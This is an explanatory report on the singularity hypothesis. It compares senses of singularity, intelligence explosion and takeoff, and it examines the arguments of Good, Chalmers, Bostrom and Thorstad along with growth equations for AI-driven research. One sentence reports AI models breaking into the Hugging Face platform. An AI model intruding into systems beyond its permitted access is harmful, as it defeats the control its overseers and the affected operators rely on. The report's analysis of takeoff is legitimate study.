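# The singularity hypothesis and the importance of AI developers

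## What singularity, intelligence explosion and takeoff mean

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) that improves AI will drastically accelerate technological progress within a short time. Its supporters expect a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones, until years of progress take months or less. They often also argue that this acceleration would make the conduct of the organisations that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, matter more than it does now, because their decisions would take effect faster and leave everyone else less time to respond.

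Either claim could be true without the other. Progress could accelerate while a dozen developers advanced at the same pace, so that no single one made much difference. Developers' conduct could also matter a great deal without any acceleration, just as the conduct of banks and drug companies matters.

Both claims depend on terms with several meanings, which writers often conflate. The introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), for instance, describes a widespread belief in the AI world that AI's growing ability to improve itself will cause a "fast takeoff", which will create a technological singularity. Self-improvement, takeoff and singularity are different things, and someone could believe in self-improvement but reject the other two.

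### How an AI model is built and improved

Today's leading AI systems rest on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over a vast body of text. Such a run needs tens of thousands of specialist chips and enormous energy, according to *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). It can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers then train the model further. On mathematics and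 coding problems, for example, the model produces many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to the ones that worked. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, as Riemer and Peter also note.

Much of the research happens before the large training run begins. Researchers test ideas for a better network design, cleaner data or a faster training method on a small model, because a full-scale run is too expensive to use on an untested idea. They then estimate from the small result what the change would do at full size. Developers must therefore divide their compute, meaning hardware and processing, among these experiments, the final training run, and the running of finished models, including models that work on the developer's own research.

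A developer can get a better model by using more compute or by using the same compute more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The paper gives a simple illustration in which better algorithms made it 700 times faster, between 2019 and 2026, to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

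AI could speed up software progress sooner than hardware progress, because better chips need factories that take years to build, whereas a developer can use an improved model in its own research almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on what they call a software-driven intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, pose the same problem by imagining that the stock of hardware stops growing on the day AI can do all the research.

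"All the research" covers a range of jobs. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, in the Hindustan Times, lists data scientists who work on theory, coders who put it into practice, systems engineers who turn toy models into full-scale ones, people who hunt for new training data, and safety teams who check the result. Some of these jobs are easier to automate than others. AI already writes a great deal of code, and AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has designed new algorithms, work that had seemed safer from automation than most. But humans may still be needed for some time to negotiate with owners for collections of undigitised scientific papers.

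### Four senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered this subject through the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster pace of technology, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge repeated this recollection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered the creation of greater-than-human intelligence essential, and he called this event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

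Vinge's singularity is thus a horizon beyond which prediction fails. He thought the change would come very fast, but a fast change that forecasters had correctly predicted would not fit this description well. He named four routes to the singularity, not all of them through AI: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces that join people closely to machines, and biological improvement of the human brain.

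Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, popularized a broader use of the term. He argues that technology as a whole has been accelerating for a very long time, and that the singularity is the period when change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow. He treats machine intelligence as the latest and largest product of this acceleration, whereas Vinge treats superhuman intelligence as the cause.

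In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism most people now associate with the singularity. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he inferred that such a machine would set off what he called an "intelligence explosion".

In mathematics, a quantity has a finite-time singularity if, according to the equation that describes it, it grows past every finite value before some definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) stresses that this is a property of a model. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real capability to become infinite. The equation may describe events well for a while, but it must stop doing so before that date.

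The differences between kinds of growth are easier to see in numbers. The table follows four quantities that all start at 1.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, here 2. The other two columns eventually grow faster than any exponential. In the double exponential column, the yearly factor grows from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. The numbers soon become enormous, but the quantity has a finite value at every date. The hyperbolic column takes two and a half years to double for the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely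 many doublings therefore fit into five years, which makes this the only column with a singularity. Yet it has the lowest values of the four for most of the period and doesn't rise above the linear column until year 4. Ord complains that much recent modelling treats all faster-than-exponential growth as hyperbolic.

### From self-improvement to explosion

"Recursive self-improvement" is the most loosely defined of these terms. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading companies apply it to any contribution AI makes to improving models, and others only to AI that does the whole job on its own. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that a mild form has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Cunningham and colleagues find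 the same range of meanings in the research literature, from a technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost any technology in human history, to one that has fully automated that process.

Ord uses the term broadly, to cover cases where humans still do nearly all the work, where AI does all of it, and where the gains soon taper off. This broad sense is more useful because it leaves the outcome open, so this report uses it too. The term here means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build the next ones, with or without human help.

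Full automation of AI research is a much stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from what they call automatability, the point at which AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A developer could reach that point and still employ people because regulations required it or the organisation was slow to change.

Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration as self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress without growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. AI's rapid progress so far does not show that this is happening, because developers have kept adding chips and researchers. In principle, one could test for it by freezing a developer's hiring and its stock of chips and checking whether its progress still accelerated.

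Recent work defines "intelligence explosion" in two incompatible ways. Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. At ten times the present pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks. If Ord is right that no real capability becomes infinite, the first kind of explosion can occur only in equations, but the second could happen in a laboratory and matter enormously. This report therefore uses the second definition from here on. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a precise test for when such an explosion has begun.

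None of these developments necessarily leads to the next. Recursive self-improvement need not end in full automation, because AI may go on helping with code for decades while some other part of the research still needs people. Full automation need not produce acceleration either. Suppose a fully automated laboratory builds a new model every six months, but improvements get harder to find, so that the first new model is 40 per cent better than its predecessor, the next 20 per cent, the next 10 per cent, and so on. Capability then levels off at about twice its starting value. Cunningham and colleagues single out this possibility because Good's inference leaves it out, and they add that a shortage of compute or data could also stall the loop.

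Even self-sustaining acceleration can fall short of an explosion. Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but it may be weak or brief. If the pace rose by half and then stopped rising, three years of progress at the old pace would still take two years. Some acceleration can also come before full automation. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this depends on how strongly better AI raises the rate of further improvement, and AI that does most of the research might raise it enough.

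### How fast is a takeoff?

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains it in terms of the share of AI research that AI does. An early coding assistant might do 1 per cent of the work of creating its successor, a later system 5 or 50 per cent, and a system able to do anything a human can do would by definition be able to do all of it. Takeoff is gradual if the early shares already speed up progress noticeably, and abrupt if little happens until the share is close to 100 per cent.

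In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Many recent writers would also call a takeoff of several months fast. In this report, "fast" likewise means months or less, which includes some takeoffs that Bostrom would call moderate.

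Classifying takeoffs by how long they take requires agreement on when they start and end, and AI Impacts notes that the criteria are usually vague. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, avoided this problem by proposing a test based on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year means 100 per cent. At its recent growth rate of roughly 3 per cent, the world economy takes more than two decades to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest global growth on record. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely because people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first, and an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would already transform the world.

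The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. In the year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much, total output doubles. Four years before the start of that year, AI produced about 1 per cent as much as humans did, so the total roughly doubled over those four years too, and ordinary human growth makes it a full doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow. Yet AI's contribution to growth over the five years is about 2, 7, 20, 50 and 100 per cent, and someone living through the second of those years might reasonably think that nothing unusual was happening.

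Bostrom's scheme and Christiano's test can also give different results for the same events. A developer might use a powerful system only for its own research and go from human-level to far more capable AI within weeks. That takeoff would be very quick in calendar time, but world output would hardly have moved. Chan and colleagues observe that developers use the relevant systems internally first, which makes output a poor early warning even if it is a good measure of how far AI has changed the world.

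### Altman's remark and a reply from Sydney

On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Whether he was right depends on the sense of the word. In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a date in an equation, so nobody can be in one. Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Some weeks after Altman's remark, Chan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at the company can complete. Vinge's singularity also requires greater-than-human intelligence. The remark is easier to defend under Kurzweil's broad usage, but mainly because a long acceleration has no clear threshold.

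Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense is under way, since AI helps to build AI. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that this feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. An intelligence explosion would show up as a break from the progress of the last few years, which Chan and colleagues describe as rapid but largely steady.

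Riemer and Peter, of the University of Sydney, replied within days that Altman was wrong. They say the term "has a precise meaning", which they credit to Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself faster than people can predict or control. Vinge's own account was broader, since two of his four routes go through people rather than self-improving machines. First, they argue that today's models cannot make themselves smarter, because their weights do not change while they run. The models that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that month learned nothing from it, and any improvement still needs a training run that humans start. Second, they reject the whole idea of surpassing human intelligence, because AI beats nearly everyone at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so there is no single scale on which it could overtake us.

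This is a fair reply to the claim that superhuman machines have already begun to redesign themselves, but it has less force against the singularity hypothesis. A model with fixed weights can still write the code that trains its replacement, so the feedback loop runs from one model to the next, by way of the developer. Automation is incomplete because humans start the training run, but if AI did nearly everything else, the human step might take very little time. The lack of a single scale of intelligence is a problem for claims about AI overtaking "human intelligence" as a whole, but an intelligence explosion requires only that AI become good enough at AI research. A system could do that while remaining very bad at much of what a child does easily.

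## The argument from self-improving machines, premise by premise

AI could become very good at AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. The classic argument that it would set one off comes from I. J. Good's article of 1965 and takes up only a few sentences. In numbered steps it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
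3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, in which machines leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, because they mostly spell out the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. They don't show that such a machine will exist, but Good's argument is about what would follow if it did. Step 4 is the first questionable one, because a machine that designs better machines than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself.

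The philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. It is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

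This produces a sequence of ever better machines, but leaves open how fast they arrive and how much better each one is. Suppose each machine is 10 per cent better than its predecessor but takes twice as long to design. If the first takes a year, the tenth arrives after 1,023 years and is only 2.6 times as good as the starting point. Even if every generation took exactly one year, a thousandfold improvement would take more than seventy years, and growth would stay at 10 per cent a year. The ability to design a better machine therefore does not guarantee improvement at an increasing rate. To reach step 4, Good's argument needs the further premise that the gains stay large enough and the generations short enough.

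### Chalmers's repair

Chalmers rebuilds the argument with three levels of ability. "AI" in his terminology means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In his version, each step holds only if no "defeater" intervenes:

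1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So the world will have AI++ before too long.

He suggests reading "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, which makes his conclusion much milder than a prediction of a fast takeoff. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. The definition has to be this narrow because the conclusion would be nearly empty if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence.

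Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

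The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Some methods are extendible, meaning that people can easily improve them to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers points out, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which makes this premise easier to accept now than in 2010.

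The third premise carries Good's argument, and here Chalmers supplies what Good left out. His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. To state it exactly, let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the intelligence of the best system that x could create. The thesis says that whenever a is more intelligent than b,

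G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose that people are system 0 and create system 1, which is δ times as intelligent as they are, with δ greater than 1. The thesis implies that the best system that system 1 can create is at least δ times as intelligent as the best that people can create. People created system 1, so the best system they can create is at least as intelligent as system 1. System 1 can therefore create a system 2 that is at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and the same reasoning applies to each later system. If δ is 1.1 and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough. Chalmers points out that the thesis need only hold over a range like this one and for one type of system.

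But if it fails within that range, the conclusion can fail too. Chalmers himself considers a case in which each generation gains half as much as the one before, so the total gain levels off, as it does for the automated laboratory described earlier.

The proof also contains no dates. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence. Proportionality doesn't establish that speed, so he adds the premise that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the human brain. A more dramatic version of this idea is the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who later became known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, gave a short version in a 1996 essay that he has since marked as obsolete. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the designers experience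 it, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling then takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers adds that physics would stop the process at some point, though perhaps far above human level.

Chalmers groups the ways his argument could fail into three kinds. Structural obstacles prevent intelligence from amplifying itself. People might be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the returns might diminish. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, doesn't bring other important abilities with it, such as doing science or waging war. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which stop people or AI systems from using their ability to build more intelligent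 systems. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks that if there is no singularity, the most likely reason is that people or AI systems choose not to build the next system.

### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts speed into the argument from the start. Its formula is

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

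Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level. If twenty researchers achieve in a year what ten used to achieve, recalcitrance has doubled.

The formula's prediction depends on how the two quantities change as intelligence, I, rises. When the system does its own design work, one can suppose that optimisation power is proportional to I.

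| Optimisation power | Recalcitrance | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | linear |
| proportional to I | constant | exponential |
| constant | proportional to 1/I | exponential |
| proportional to I | proportional to 1/I | hyperbolic |
| proportional to I | proportional to I | linear |

The last row is a simple example of the reply to Good. The system improves itself, and each version is a better designer than the one before, but progress never speeds up because the problem gets harder exactly as fast as the designer gets better.

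Bostrom's explosive scenario is the fourth row with some human help. He supposes that before the system can contribute much to its own design, a roughly constant human effort doubles its capacity every 18 months. That is the third row, and it implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Then the system begins to add its own effort. According to Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence in this model takes 7.5 months to double and 17.9 months to reach a thousand times its starting value, and it becomes infinite after 18. These figures fit the equation

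dI/dt = k I (1 + I),

in which I starts at 1, the 1 inside the bracket is the constant human effort, the I beside it is the system's own effort, and k is the rate that would double I every 18 months if people worked alone. At the start the system contributes exactly as much as the people do. After a year it contributes almost four times as much, and most of the growth comes in the final weeks. The whole explosion thus depends on the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling.

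### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against this assumption and others like it. Earlier critics had mostly denied that general intelligence is a coherent notion or that machines would reach the human level soon. Thorstad accepts both claims for the sake of argument. He rejects the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and history has reached a fundamental break.

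Growth of this kind has to be fast and sustained. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, but only twenty if it doubled every two years. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth. But rapid growth often stops. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model published in 1960 fitted a hyperbola to the trend and predicted that population would reach infinity by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

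Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. First, the singularity hypothesis is extraordinary, by which he means that it has a low prior probability, so it needs correspondingly strong evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first, and he stresses that the difficulty comes from the pond, so it remains when AI replaces the human anglers. Third, a single step that nobody can speed up may hold back the whole process. Fourth, growth runs into physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and the chips that contain them overheat if they use too much power.

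In his fifth and most original reason, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it, whose exponential growth supporters often cite. He relies on a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in compute produced only roughly linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. If this holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence requires hardware to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth in intelligence requires even faster hardware growth. Thorstad also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks that intelligence is proportional to hardware must say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and must explain what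 that means.

Thorstad then turns to the two philosophers' defences. Chalmers had supported proportionality by observing that Alan Turing, with only slightly more design ability than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. Sceptics can accept that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall later. The example also substitutes design ability for intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves, which a self-amplifying process requires.

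Thorstad argues against the five reasons Bostrom gives for low recalcitrance in *Superintelligence*. Three describe plausible improvements. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it runs faster, train a system on a collection as large as the Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. Thorstad sees no reason to expect any of these gains to be large and lasting enough for an explosion. The other two are that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap, and that a system might begin to improve itself rapidly once its general reasoning is good enough, but he thinks these merely restate the hypothesis.

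Thorstad's sharpest criticism is of the 18-month doubling, which assumes that machine intelligence doubled at about this pace while the effort behind it stayed roughly constant. He denies both. He argues that hardware doubled but intelligence did not keep up, and that chipmakers sustained even the hardware trend only by vastly expanding their research. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. If he is right, the fourth row of the table loses its support, and the outcome could be nearer the fifth.

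This is a strong criticism of Bostrom's use of the evidence. It does not show that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and Thorstad doesn't claim that it does. He argues that supporters of the hypothesis bear the burden of proof and have not met it, so nobody should put much confidence in the hypothesis for now. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper (Thorstad 2022) but used the milder "undersupported" in the published abstract.

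### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad's objection about linear gains depends on the unit of measurement. Chalmers had already noticed that if his own argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. Rescaling can also make Thorstad's linear gains exponential. Chess players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength improve exponentially, by about tenfold every decade. Nothing about chess determines which measure shows the program's true growth in ability, and general intelligence has no agreed unit.

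Thorstad anticipates part of this. He says supporters who dislike his measures should offer others that show consistent exponential growth, and explain why growth on those measures would bring the powers they attribute to superintelligence. The demand for an explanation is fair, because picking a scale on which a curve bends upwards proves nothing about the world. But it applies to linear scales as well. We can't tell from a steady rise in Elo whether a similar rise in research skill would leave the pace of research unchanged or multiply it.

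Chalmers offers a way around the problem. His argument could rest on a self-amplifying capacity other than intelligence, such as programming ability, as long as large enough increases in it bring increases in other capacities that people care about. A commenter on the forum post *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, makes a similar argument about research labour. The commenter thinks the strongest arguments are about whether the effective research output of AI grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. If it does, progress accelerates even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. This might not make any single system orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person, but it could provide orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people do, which may matter just as much.

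This reply also limits what the fishing analogy can prove, because an emptier pond slows the catch only if the number of anglers doesn't keep up. In the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, a defender of Thorstad accepts this, saying that the paper presents diminishing returns as a reason for doubt, which a strong enough growth argument could overcome. Another commenter asks what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would satisfy Thorstad. His case against Bostrom suggests that a record of research gains keeping pace with the rising difficulty of research would do so, and people can look for such a record before any explosion begins.

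Counting labour instead of intelligence has its own problem, because it is unclear how much research extra copies of an AI would do. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author assume by default that AI research effort rises in proportion to the compute used for it, after allowing for better algorithms. A reader objected that doubling a model's thinking time does not double the quality of its answers, and that a thousand copies of one model share the same blind spots, whereas a thousand human researchers have different ideas and training.

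The co-author answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Copies of Ava could work on different problems and learn different things, while a laboratory that kept hiring would have to accept less and less able researchers. The reader accepted that a few copies might increase output almost in proportion, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory". Both points seem right, and they concern different numbers of copies. The thought experiment shows that copying can beat hiring at first, but not how many copies a laboratory could add before losing that advantage.

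In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Davidson and a co-author also separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments behind it and is less vulnerable to the objections. They defend the strong version too, with evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do, quickly and in ways that matter for safety.

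Much of the disagreement therefore concerns how far the acceleration has to go. One reader of *Summary* asked why an explosion had to last more than a few days. The reply was that a short burst of accelerating growth would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader still disagreed, arguing that for people the break would come when they stopped being the most intelligent agents, however long growth continued.

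Thorstad's case is strongest against Chalmers's AI++ and Bostrom's 18-month explosion, and weaker against the more modest explosion that Chan and colleagues describe. Making five years of progress in six months requires a tenfold speed-up for half a year. That would still be extraordinary, but it would not require machines to surpass people as much as people surpass mice, and growth could flatten afterwards, as population growth did.

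### Could progress jump?

Modest AI could also become very powerful AI through one or two large leaps, without sustained acceleration. The person who argued under *Summary* that sustained growth is needed allowed for this, but thought that leaps were harder to defend and that relying on them abandoned the classic appeal to recursive self-improvement. Thorstad accepts that emergent abilities exist, meaning abilities that appear in larger models with little warning in smaller ones, but he sees no argument yet that they would lead to a leap as large as one to superintelligence.

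Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had the best-known dispute about leaps in late 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI could cross a threshold, start rewriting itself and outstrip the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He pointed to human evolution. The brains of humans and chimpanzees share most of their design, and the changes between them took little time by evolutionary standards, yet only humans have been to the Moon. An AI that redesigned itself would have a further advantage, because it would get better at designing as it improved, whereas evolution did not get better at designing brains as brains improved.

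Hanson replied that progress has nearly always come from many small innovations by many people, who copy from and trade with one another. No inventor of a new tool has used it to outgrow the whole economy. He also thought that an intelligent system needs a vast stock of knowledge and skill more than it needs a few deep insights into design, and that no small team is likely to assemble that stock alone. He expected that brain emulations might one day make the world economy double in months or weeks, but that the growth would be spread across the economy. The two men disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

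Christiano's case for continuous takeoff rests on the claim that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI would therefore speed up AI progress a little before anyone built an excellent one. Christiano also disputes the lesson drawn from chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting their ancestors for skill at technology or science, so it could leave large and easy gains untouched until they happened to become useful. AI developers constantly pursue useful abilities and are less likely to overlook gains of that size. This is a reason to expect smooth progress on whatever developers are trying to improve, but it gives less assurance about abilities that nobody is measuring.

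AI Impacts examined several dozen historical trends in technology to find out how common jumps have been. Its researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. They found ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Large jumps are therefore possible but uncommon, and they are probably rarer than the sample suggests, because the researchers looked for cases where jumps were likely.

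The nuclear example also shows that whether progress looks abrupt depends on the measure. The first atomic bombs raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by an amount that would have taken thousands of years at the earlier rate of progress. But they were so expensive that there was no clear jump in energy per dollar. An AI breakthrough could look just as abrupt on a test of reasoning, yet be so expensive to run that it has little effect on the pace of research at first.

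### What is conceptual and what can be measured

Some parts of the argument can be assessed without data. If every system can build a successor that is better by the same ratio, it follows arithmetically that after enough generations the systems will exceed any finite multiple of human intelligence. Bostrom's formula is true by definition, because recalcitrance means the effort needed per unit of improvement, so the formula cannot support a forecast by itself. Whether intelligence is a single quantity, and on what scale to measure it, is also largely a conceptual question, and Chalmers shows that supporters can avoid it by naming a more specific ability.

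The premises that decide between an explosion and a fizzle are empirical. Researchers can measure how well AI does AI research, how much more research gets done with a better model or more copies, and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. They can also measure how long each generation takes, check whether skill at AI research brings other skills, and look for jumps above the earlier trend. Proportionality is also an empirical claim, because it concerns returns to research. Chalmers and Thorstad argue about it mostly from examples, but a series of measurements would be better evidence than one anecdote about Turing.

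Chalmers's motivational defeaters fit neither group. Measurements can show that an AI system is able to build a better successor, but the sequence ends there if the people or systems in control decide not to build it.

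## When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes the speed explosion, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the series 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + ... adds up to 48 months, because each term covers half of the time that remains.

For this to work, every doubling must take the same amount of design work, AI programs running on these computers must do all of that work, and every part of it must go faster when the computers do. Ord sees great obstacles to this for chips. Each doubling has needed more researchers and more capital than the last, and there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation.

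Whether the loop speeds up depends on how fast the design work grows compared with the capacity to do it. If each doubling in speed takes twice as much work as the one before, designers who are twice as fast still need 24 months every time, so the loop doesn't speed up. If the work triples each time, the doublings take 24, 36 and 54 months, and progress fades even though machines are still designing faster machines.

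### Jones's equation

Most recent models of AI self-improvement express this comparison with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an AI worker. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour. A full version of the equation also has a constant for each researcher's productivity, but a suitable choice of units makes it 1.

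The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work and all have to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect economists call fishing out.

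The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = L^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above 0, the growth rate falls as A rises. When β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles. To keep the growth rate steady, a laboratory must keep hiring. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, it needs four times as many researchers after each doubling of A. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because it allowed the human population, and with it the supply of researchers, to grow exponentially too.

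### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. The amount of research labour is then the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A with which the software uses it, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = C^λ A^(λ−β)

A now affects the growth rate in two opposite ways. More efficient software means more AI workers, which raises the growth rate in proportion to A^λ. It also means that the easier improvements are gone, which lowers the growth rate in proportion to A^β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Since β is positive, the condition for speeding up is the same as

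r = λ/β > 1.

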